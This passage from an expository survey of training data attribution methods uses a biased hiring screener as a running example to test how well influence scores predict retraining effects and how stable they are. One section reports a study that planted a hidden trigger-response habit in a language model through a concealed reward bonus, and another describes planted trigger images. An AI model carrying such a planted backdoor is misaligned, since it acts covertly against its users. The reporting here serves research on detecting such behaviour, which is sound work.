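Even perfect measurements can produce different scores when a model can learn the same thing from either of two sources. Suppose the old office and a second office both rejected most women, and a screener learns the full pattern from either office's records. The gap is then 12 points with both sources, 12 with either one alone, and 4 with neither.

| Sources in the training data | Actual gap | Linear datamodel's prediction |
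|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 14 |
| Old office only | 12 | 10 |
| Second office only | 12 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 6 |

Each source has a leave-one-out effect of 12 − 12 = 0. Deleting both would narrow the gap by 8 points, but adding their leave-one-out effects predicts no change. Garima and colleagues make the same objection to leave-one-out effects for data that contain copies.

A linear datamodel fitted to the four cases gives each source an effect of 4. For example, the average gap is 12 when the old office's records are present and (12 + 4)/2 = 8 when they are absent, a difference of 4. When both sources are present, the model predicts a gap of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, but the actual gap is 12. It correctly predicts that deleting both sources would narrow the gap by 8 points, but wrongly predicts that deleting only one would narrow it by 4.

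The effect of 4 points depends on how often the subsets include each source. If each source has an independent chance p of being included, the datamodel's effect is 8(1 − p), which is 0.8 points if p is 90% and 7.2 if p is 10%. Large subsets nearly always include at least one of the sources, which keeps the gap at 12. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, enough similar photographs remain that no single one seems to matter.

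Drawing individual records at random makes this worse. A random half of the data would contain about half of each office's records, so almost no subset would lack an office completely. To estimate the effect of whole offices, the employer should include or exclude each office as a unit. This also takes much less computation, because five offices have only 32 combinations. The employer could train a screener on each combination, preferably with several seeds.

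Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to share credit. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the sources could join the training set. The old office adds 8 points if it joins before the second office and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 4. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the idea to training data and showed that, apart from a scaling constant, only this rule gives zero to data that never makes a difference, equal credit to interchangeable data, and scores that add up when one adds measurements together. Shapley values and datamodels agree in the two-office example but can differ in others. With three interchangeable sources, any one of which is enough to keep the gap at 12, each source's Shapley value is 2.67 points, while a linear datamodel fitted to all eight combinations gives each 2.

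TracIn's scores depend on the order in which the model trains on the records. Suppose the gap is 4 points after training on the other records. Training on the old office's records then raises it to 12, and training on the second office's records leaves it there. The ideal version of TracIn would give the old office 8 points and the second office none. If the second office's records came before the old office's, the second office would get the 8 points and the old office none.

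The old office's score can therefore correctly be 0, 4 or 8 points, depending on what is measured. Deleting its records would not change the gap. Including them changes the gap by 4 points on average across the four combinations. The gap grew by 8 points while the screener was training on them. An employer could truthfully report 0 and a critic 4, but readers of either report would not learn that deleting both offices' records would cut the gap from 12 points to 4.

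## How well do the scores predict what happens when data are removed?

An attribution score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without certain data, so researchers can test the score by removing the data, retraining and measuring the change. Influence functions predicted the change well for simple models but mostly failed to for deep networks. MAGIC, another attribution method, predicts the effect of small random removals almost perfectly in some settings, but in a later test on a much longer training run, its scores did little better than chance.

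### Three ways to test the scores

The oldest test is the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects. Pearson correlation measures how close the results lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

Removing one hiring record out of 10,000 barely changes the screener, so the true effect can be smaller than the random difference between two training runs. To avoid this problem, the linear datamodeling score is based on removing many examples at once. The employer would calculate it in four steps.

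1. Draw 100 random subsets of the data, each leaving out 100 of the 10,000 records.
2. Train a screener on each subset and measure φ, such as the gap between the two groups' average scores.
3. Predict φ for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the missing records.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 measurements.

Most papers do this for many test cases and report the average.

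If the seed varies, noise in the retrained models lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the Pearson version:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance in φ from random training choices divided by the variance from the choice of data. This λ is different from the damping term. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, λ was typically 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language tasks, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.92 and 0.85 with one model per subset. A low score can come from noisy measurements as well as from poor predictions.

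A third test is to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used it to study how a language model with 67 million parameters learns grammatical patterns from sentences that do not contain them. Across 15 patterns, removing the most influential of these sentences lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random ones. The researchers trained 270 models for this test, but they caution that it does not establish that the scores predict the size of the effect, and that influence functions may miss redundancy within a group of examples.

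All three tests require retraining, which takes too much compute for the largest models. *LoRIF* (2026) recommends the tail-patch score as a substitute. To calculate it, researchers train the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measure whether it improves on the target. This score rose in line with the linear datamodeling score across all but one of the attribution methods compared. But it measures the effect of training more on an example, while a claim about the old office is about the effect of removing records.

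### The early dispute

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on logistic regression with 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predictions closely matched the actual changes. They then tested a small convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) with about 2,600 parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, although training had not fully converged.

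*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the test on the same kind of tiny network and on larger ones. For the digit image that was hardest for each network, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for the tiny network, 0.51 for one with 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The correlation also depended on training settings. On a very small network that classified flowers, it was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it, but some networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better without the penalty.

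Basu and colleagues also found that, in the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with middling scores than for the highest-scoring ones. Among the highest-scoring images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. An expert who checks only the top-ranked hiring records could therefore overestimate how accurate the scores are for the rest.

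The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where correlations were below 0.15. However, the retraining used to check the scores was itself unreliable here. Basu and colleagues retrained by continuing from the finished model for two more passes through the data. When they did this without removing anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training photograph.

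Bae and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They took five networks trained on images of digits and removed 20 random training examples from each, one at a time. The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The same estimates had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function, a small adjustment to the existing model. Twenty removals per network is a small sample, but the difference between the two sets of correlations is large.

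Researchers disagree about how much the starting point of retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found that continuing to train the finished model gave similar results to retraining from scratch, but Bae and colleagues count the difference between the two among the main sources of error. Someone challenging an employer's screening model will usually care how it would behave if trained from scratch without certain records, so a test that only continues training may be too lenient.

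### MAGIC's near-perfect predictions

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three tasks. In one, they trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training images. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. In another, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions paired with answers. MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed a random 1% of the examples, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

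MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, with predicted losses nearly equal to the actual losses. The losses that TRAK and EK-FAC predicted were of the wrong order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

These results depend on fixed randomness, smooth training and full access to the original run, which are MAGIC's usual conditions. Each retrained model had the same starting parameters and data order, apart from the missing examples. This put TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because they estimate an average over many training runs. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose from 1% towards 20%.

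The old office supplied exactly 20% of the hiring records. Those records are also similar to one another, whereas each removal in the test was a random sample of the whole dataset. The Gemma result is further limited to the fine-tuning data, so these scores would not trace a prejudice the model had learned from the text it was first trained on.

### Longer training runs

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. They measured the loss on problems that required adding and then multiplying. The training data contained problems with each operation alone and problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none in the tested order.

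MAGIC failed over the smaller model's full training run of 30,518 steps. As the calculation worked backwards through training, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% per step over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the gradient during the backward calculation, which left the trained model unchanged. Every score was now finite, but the linear datamodeling scores in two runs were 0.22 and 0.17. Each came from 12 subsets, so neither was distinguishable from zero. Making the training smoother did not solve the problem either, because a strong enough change to AdamW stopped the model from learning the arithmetic.

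Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues trained saved copies of the larger model for 100 more steps each and examined only the data used in those steps. The scores were between 0.86 and 0.99 at four stages of learning. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps. Batch size changed along with the number of steps in these tests, so the length of the stretch may not be the only reason for the difference.

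The size of each training step also affects how well the scores predict the effects of removing data. Deng and colleagues measured this for AdamW-influence, their extension of SGD-influence to the AdamW algorithm. They trained four kinds of model with different step sizes and calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the actual effects of leaving examples out.

| Model and data | Step size | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
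|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
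| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Larger steps made both sets of scores less accurate for every model. With AdamW-influence, the convolutional network's correlation fell from 0.791 to 0.090 when the step size rose a hundredfold, and Llama's ranged from 0.276 to 0.665. Each step adds a small error because the method approximates a curve with a straight line, and these errors accumulate until training ends. Scores were therefore more accurate for examples used near the end of training than for those used early.

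The test was also easier than predicting the effect of removing a record altogether. Deng and colleagues left each example out of a single training step and kept everything else the same. If training passes through the hiring records five times, this removes one of a record's five uses. The correlations in the table do not measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing all five uses, let alone of removing 2,000 records.

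Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. On two small networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. It could help an expert decide which scores to distrust, but the developer has usually chosen the step size long before anyone asks about attribution.

### Removing a whole kind of data

Lee and colleagues also tested large removals that were not random. The arithmetic data came in four kinds: worked examples, basic facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and computer code. They removed one kind at a time, each time starting with a copy of the larger model that was just beginning to solve the test problems and training it for eight passes through the remaining data. Each removal took out 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text, or 12.5%.

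After a random removal of the same size, the model solved 148 of the 200 test problems on average. It solved none without the worked examples, 126 without the basic facts, 139 without the code and 144 without the explanations. The worked examples used the same layout as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

Adding up the attribution scores would have wrongly suggested that removing the worked examples would have little effect. Many of them were among the most helpful 5% of blocks and many others were among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. The scores covered only 100 steps of training, while the removal lasted for eight passes, which may explain some of the difference between the predicted and actual effects.

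Lee and colleagues found that removing kinds of data with a larger share of extreme scores did more damage. Ranking the kinds by that share gave exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. With only four kinds, however, an exact match would occur by chance one time in 24. The share of extreme scores also doesn't estimate how many problems the model would fail to solve.

### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

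Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training one language model on text that included a learnable property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and another on text without it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the first model's success depended on the removed text. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each question had the property.

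For the largest set of ordinary text, with 5.6 billion tokens, the best method for each property achieved the following precision.

| Property | Share of top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts linking two names, such as a country and its capital | 35% |

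For facts learned from Wikipedia, the figure was 26%. A standard keyword search did better than every influence function on "himself" and "herself", and all of its top ten sentences had the pattern. It matched the best influence function on word order in questions and did worse on the other properties.

The scores could still be right despite a low figure, because many of the other sentences were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to link "boy" with "himself". Even removing all the sentences that contained a fact lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points. The model may have answered some questions using clues spread across other sentences.

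An expert in a hiring case would face the same ambiguity. If the ten records with the highest scores came from several offices, the method might have failed to find the old office's records, or the other records might really have contributed. The expert could not tell which from the records' origins alone, and would have to remove the records and retrain the model.

The best results for two of the grammatical patterns also depended on comparing a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, rather than ranking by the correct sentence alone. Outside a controlled test, the right comparison may be unclear. The experiment used small models and a single seed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attribution could lead to unwarranted blame.

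### Reinforcement learning

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, to test whether attribution could find its source. The habit was to produce the meaningless word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another meaningless word, "frobnitz". The model learned it through a short introduction to the habit, followed by a hidden bonus for some responses that contained "QZXBT".

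In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the rate of this behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect. The rewarded responses were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and an accurate method should find them.

About 40% of the attribution methods' top-ranked responses had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But Nautiyal got almost the same result by ranking responses only by the size of their gradients, ignoring the habit. This simple ranking matched or beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs.

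This is because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The bonus created differences in reward, so training steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The methods had mostly identified the steps in which the model learned something. They also could not distinguish between responses within a step, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient per step. When Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each response, the results were weak and varied between runs.

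*RL-IF* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a method that follows the effects of data through later rounds of training. On two simulated robot tasks, its scores predicted the effect of removing random subsets of the data substantially better than TracIn's. That test covered two rounds of training and relied on the assumption that the effects of separate samples roughly add up.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

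The linear datamodeling score does not measure the size of an effect, so it cannot test a claim that the old office's records account for 4 points of the gap. The score is a rank correlation, and as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, a rank correlation stays the same under any change to the predictions that preserves their order. Doubling every prediction, or dividing it by 1,000, would leave the score unchanged.

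Suppose an employer removes four groups of records in turn and compares the results with two methods' predictions.

| Group removed | Actual narrowing of the gap, in points | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Method A has a perfect rank correlation, but all its predictions are ten times too small. Method B's rank correlation is only 0.2, but its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.3 points. Method A would be better for deciding which of the last three groups to inspect first, and Method B for estimating how much of the gap the first group caused. Pearson correlation would not reveal Method A's error either, because its predictions are proportional to the actual effects.

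A paper that reports only a rank correlation gives no reason to trust the size of its estimates. Reporting the average error in percentage points would solve this problem. MAGIC does well by that standard on small random removals, where its predicted losses are close to the actual ones. However, these experiments mostly tested predictions of the loss on individual test cases or passages, while a gap between groups is a difference between two averages. Errors in the individual predictions might cancel out or all push the gap in the same direction.

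Random subsets also provide little information about the effect of removing a whole office's records. If the employer leaves out 100 of the 10,000 records at random, about 20 of them (usually between 12 and 28) will come from the old office. The test therefore compares screeners trained on almost the same share of the old office's records. A method can do very well on this test and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing all 2,000.

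## Would a second training run point to the same data?

Suppose the employer retrains the screener on the same 10,000 records, changing only the random seed. The selection-rate gap may not recur, and different records may get the highest attribution scores. Whether different attribution methods pick out the same records is a separate issue.

A finding can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines language models that all began to behave harmfully after training on bad advice, but the most and least influential training examples were not the same for every model. These were different models rather than repeated runs of one model, but a screener's gap could likewise recur across runs while the top-ranked records changed.

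### Do the same examples rank highest?

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Four of the networks differed only in their starting parameters. The researchers scored every training image's influence on each of 200 test images and compared the scores between pairs of networks.

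| Method | Rank correlation between two networks' scores | Overlap in the highest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, with checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% |

Two random rankings would overlap by 10%. The leave-one-out result is the most troubling because it comes from actual retraining rather than an estimate. Removing the same image had almost unrelated effects in two networks that started from different parameters.

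Averaging scores over several networks made some methods more consistent. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared TracIn scores averaged over 20 networks with those averaged over another 20, the overlap was 82%, up from 62% for pairs of single networks. The overlap for influence functions stayed at 29%.

Stable scores can still be wrong. In a second task, which used handwritten letters, the researchers planted mislabelled images that carried a visual trigger. One simple method multiplies the gradients of a training image and a test image in the finished model. Its averaged scores overlapped by 78% but did not pick out the planted images.

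Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether leave-one-out effects stand out from the randomness of training. They trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, and used five late checkpoints from each run. With 500 training photographs from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. A low p-value would mean an effect was clearly distinguishable from noise, so most of these effects could not be clearly distinguished from it.

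Their simpler test, with 150 images of digits, shows how an attribution method can hide this noise. When the starting parameters varied, the actual effects had an average p-value of 0.33, but scores based on the angle between gradients had an average of 0.003. Someone who checked only the scores would have thought the effects were reliable. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only where the effect is large compared with the noise, which was rare.

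These experiments measured the effects of single images, which are tiny and easily hidden by noise, and they don't rule out that better methods would give more stable rankings. Lee and colleagues provide evidence against that possibility by showing that a ranking can be accurate for one run but fail to carry over to another. Their MAGIC scores for short stretches of training predicted the results of retraining well within the same run. But when they scored the same blocks of text in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), the rank correlation between runs was between −0.01 and 0.09, and the most influential 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

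The kinds of data that mattered were much more stable. In the larger model, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5% as in the training data overall. Similar patterns recurred when Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components of language models back to training data, and reports that its rankings stayed highly consistent across seeds. The paper describes this as a test of incidental randomness in its pipeline. Such a test need not involve training a new model, so the result may not conflict with Lee and colleagues' findings.

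### The error that no attribution method can remove

Suppose the employer's screener is complex enough that its gap depends on the seed. The employer trains it with five seeds, first on all the records and then without the old office's 2,000 records. Seed 1 produced the screener the employer used.

| Seed | Gap with all records | Gap without the old office's records | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
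| 1 (the screener in use) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 2 |

For an expert who does not know the seed, the best prediction of the gap without the old office's records is 9 points. The errors for the five seeds are then 1, 0, 3, 4 and 0 points, so the average squared error is 5.2. Predicting 10 points would raise it to 6.2.

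Ilyas and Engstrom divide this error into two parts. Write f̂(w) for the prediction, f(w) for the result of training with weights w, and E for the average over seeds. Then

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term is the reducible error, which is 0 for a prediction of 9 and 1 for a prediction of 10. The second term is the irreducible error, which is 5.2 whatever the expert predicts.

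Differences in data cannot explain the irreducible error, because all five runs used the same 8,000 records. The screener trained with seed 3 had a gap of 6 points, and the one trained with seed 4 had a gap of 13. An attribution method that uses only the list of training records must give the same prediction for both.

The data can still affect how widely the results vary. In the example, the variance of the gap is 2.0 with all the records and 5.2 after the employer deletes the old office's records. Attribution cannot explain why one run ended at 6 points and another at 13, but it could explain this increase in variance.

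The attribution scores also contain noise of their own. They depend on which trained model the researcher analyses, and TRAK adds more randomness when it compresses gradients. Vary and colleagues separate this noise from the noise in retraining. If c is the variance of the noise in the scores divided by the variance of the signal, then averaging the scores from E models gives approximately

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + c/E).

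If c is 3, scores from one model have half the correlation they would have without noise, and scores averaged over 12 models have 89% of it. In the hiring example, averaging brings the prediction closer to 9 points, but the irreducible error stays at 5.2.

### One model or the whole spread?

Single-model attribution avoids the irreducible error by fixing every random choice. It estimates how the screener in use would have behaved if the employer had trained it on different data. Without the old office's records, the gap would have been 8 points instead of 12, as the first row of the table shows. MAGIC makes near-perfect predictions of this kind for small random removals.

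Reusing the seed is not enough to keep the random choices the same. If the employer deletes 2,000 records from the file, the computer will shuffle the remaining records into a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom's approach avoids this by giving the unwanted records a weight of zero, which leaves all the others in their original places.

Distributional attribution keeps the randomness of training and predicts how the whole range of results depends on the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer several ways to compare the results with and without a training example. These methods give the following results for the old office's records.

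- The mean gap falls by 2 points, from 11 to 9.
- The variance rises by 3.2, from 2.0 to 5.2.
- The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of results would have to move to match the other, is about 2.3 points. To calculate it here, one sorts both sets of gaps by size, pairs them off, and takes the square root of the average squared difference.

One can estimate these changes without retraining on data that omits the records, by training several models on all the data, estimating how each would shift if an example were missing, and comparing the shifted results with the originals. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this approach to find handwritten digits that affected the variance of a model's output but had little effect on its mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions. In a small regression task, the example with the largest effect on the mean was different from the one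 with the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the results much less certain.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method could predict the distribution of results well and still do badly when tested against single runs. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know how a single record affected a single model.

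Single-model attribution suits a claim that a system harmed particular people, because it measures the effect of the data on the model that assessed them. The screener from seed 1 rejected the women, and the old office's records had a 4-point effect on that screener's gap. Distributional attribution would instead give the average effect across the five screeners, which was 2 points. It would give the same figure whichever screener the employer had used, even one of the two for which the records made no difference to the gap.

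Single-model attribution does not show whether the effect would recur with another seed. The 4-point narrowing might depend on seed 1. This matters if the complaint is about how the employer builds screeners in general, or if the employer proposes to delete the records and train a replacement with a new seed. In the example, the replacement's gap could be anywhere from 6 to 13 points. An expert could report both the single-model effect and the average effect, because averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds gives the average effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom note.

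Explaining the refusals of all 820 women separately would take 820 MAGIC calculations. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by measuring weighted combinations of many predictions, then estimating each prediction's scores from those combinations. The estimates miss whatever the combinations don't capture, so they could be inaccurate for a woman whose application was unlike the others.

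### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures influence by how easily one could tell whether a model was trained on a set of records. The paper argues that the average effect of removing data is not enough to measure its influence. In its example, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first.

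The null hypothesis is that training used the records, and the alternative is that it did not. A test can wrongly reject the null hypothesis, with probability α, or wrongly accept it, with probability β. The influence of the records is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the test is no better than guessing, μ is zero. If it can keep both error rates down to 16%, μ is about 2. Panda and colleagues use a result similar to the central limit theorem to argue that a single μ is enough to describe the whole trade-off between α and β when training consists of many similar steps.

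Measuring μ directly would require hundreds of training runs with and without the records. The f-INE method estimates μ from one run in three steps.

1. At many points during training, it compares the gradient for a test case with the gradients for a random batch, once with the records added to the batch and once without them.
2. It subtracts similar measurements from an auxiliary model, to reduce the correlation between one point in training and the next.
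3. It looks for the cut-off that best separates the "with" measurements from the "without" measurements, and calculates μ from the error rates.

This departs considerably from the definition. The model trains on all the data throughout, so f-INE never uses a model trained without the records. It also uses variation within one run as a proxy for variation between runs.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. They used three seeds and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. For each example, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across the three runs divided by the absolute value of its mean score. The average coefficient over the full dataset was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.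 f-INE also placed more than 60% of the biased examples about Biden in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

The coefficient depends on both how much the scores vary and how far they are from zero. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 vary by the same amount as scores of 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, but the first set has a coefficient of 0.5 and the second about 0.01. Part of f-INE's advantage could therefore come from having scores farther from zero. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Finding the planted examples is better evidence that the scores are useful, but it does not measure how the model would change without those examples.

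### Provenance, influence and stability

If two training runs rely on different refusals from the old office, the scores of individual records will change but the office's total may not. Adding up scores by source could therefore make attribution more stable. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this on a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small tables how to make predictions about new ones.

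They trained the model on 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it added missing values or a shortcut (a misleading clue to the answer). These records let them measure three things separately.

- Provenance is the recorded origin of a task.
- Influence is the change in the model's performance when researchers remove tasks and retrain.
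- Stability is the rank correlation between attribution scores from different seeds and checkpoints.

They measured performance on 22 real datasets by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column below shows how much more AUC fell when they removed the top-ranked tenth of tasks instead of a random tenth.

| Method | Stability of task scores | Stability of scores grouped by provenance | Extra fall in AUC |
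|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |

Grouping raised stability for every method, but only modestly. The grouped scores also form a much shorter list than the 5,000 task scores, so the comparison is imperfect. Checkpoints from one run share much of their training history, so these figures may overstate how stable the scores would be in a new run. This shared history might help explain why the figures are so much higher than Lee and colleagues' correlations for individual blocks of text.

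TRAK's scores were fairly stable, but removing its top-ranked tasks hurt performance barely more than removing random ones. Influence functions did better, especially when Bouadi and colleagues removed only 5% of the tasks. AUC then fell by 0.013, compared with an average of 0.002 across four random removals (standard deviation 0.004).

Where a training example came from was not a reliable guide to its influence either. When the researchers tested the model on data with misleading clues, shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole dataset, and 1.60 times as common in the influence function's. Yet the influence function was better at identifying which shortcut tasks affected performance most. Removing the ones it chose lowered performance by 0.030 more than removing random shortcut tasks did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn. In a hiring case, a method could fill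 the top of its ranking with the old office's records without finding the ones that contributed most to the gap. An office is also a messier category than a setting in a program that generates data.

Bouadi and colleagues point out that influence functions and TracIn can each give reproducible scores and still disagree about which tasks matter, because they define influence differently. Methods also disagree outside tabular data. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) found that a method based on important neurons selected very different training examples than influence functions and gradient similarity did.

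A method's ranking can even be stable across training runs because it doesn't depend on the question. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) found that several methods, including influence functions, ranked the same training examples highest for any test case because those examples had large gradients. If the same records had large gradients in every run, they would rank highest each time, whether the employer asked about the selection-rate gap or something unrelated.

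## Have these methods found the data behind unfair outcomes?

Several research teams have used attribution scores to decide which training data to remove, relabel or reweight, and their retrained models usually treated groups more equally. These experiments show that changing the data can reduce unfairness, but not that the changed data caused it. One method reduced unfairness that came from an earlier stage of training, and another reduced unfairness by entering false information.

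In an early example mentioned by Wang and colleagues, Brunet and co-workers used influence functions in 2019 to diagnose stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Most later studies are of models that classify people.

### Groups of records that fit a short description

A list of the 50 most influential hiring records doesn't tell an employer much unless the records have something in common. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, therefore built Gopher, a system that looks for groups with a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". They define a group's causal responsibility for a disparity as

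(disparity with all records − disparity after retraining without the group) / disparity with all records.

Pradhan and colleagues call a group of training records a root cause if retraining without it reduces the disparity without reversing it. Deleting the old office's records narrows the gap from 12 points to 8, so they count as a root cause. Their causal responsibility is one third, the share of the gap that deleting them removes.

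Gopher searches for these groups in three steps.

1. It starts with groups that share one feature and combines them into narrower groups. It drops any group that makes up less than a minimum share of the data, which was 5% in the main tests, and any combination with less responsibility than the groups it came from.
2. It estimates each group's responsibility with influence functions, including a correction for the similarity of records within a group.
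3. It ranks the groups by responsibility divided by their share of the data, and skips groups that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.

The researchers then retrained the model without each top-ranked group. The table gives the result for the highest-ranked group in each dataset. The disparity is the gap in selection rates, or its equivalent for the decision in question.

| Data | Model | Groups compared | Share of data removed | Reduction in disparity |
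|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 1,000 people | Logistic regression | Age | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Income, 48,000 people | Small neural network | Sex | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| New York police stops, 72,548 people | Logistic regression | Race | 16.9% | 25.6% |

The credit result is the most impressive, but it probably overstates the effect. Gopher searched for the groups whose removal would most reduce the disparity on a test set, and the researchers measured the reduction on the same test set. The search covered more than 13,000 candidate groups, each defined by up to four features, in a dataset of only 1,000 people. Removing the best of so many candidates is likely to reduce the disparity less among new applicants.

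Pradhan and colleagues found that the leading groups in the credit data consisted mainly of older people labelled as good credit risks. The top group was women aged 45 or over. Deleting these groups weakened the link between age and good credit. The paper suggests that such records may contain errors, but deleting them would weaken the link even if every label were correct and these borrowers had repaid their loans.

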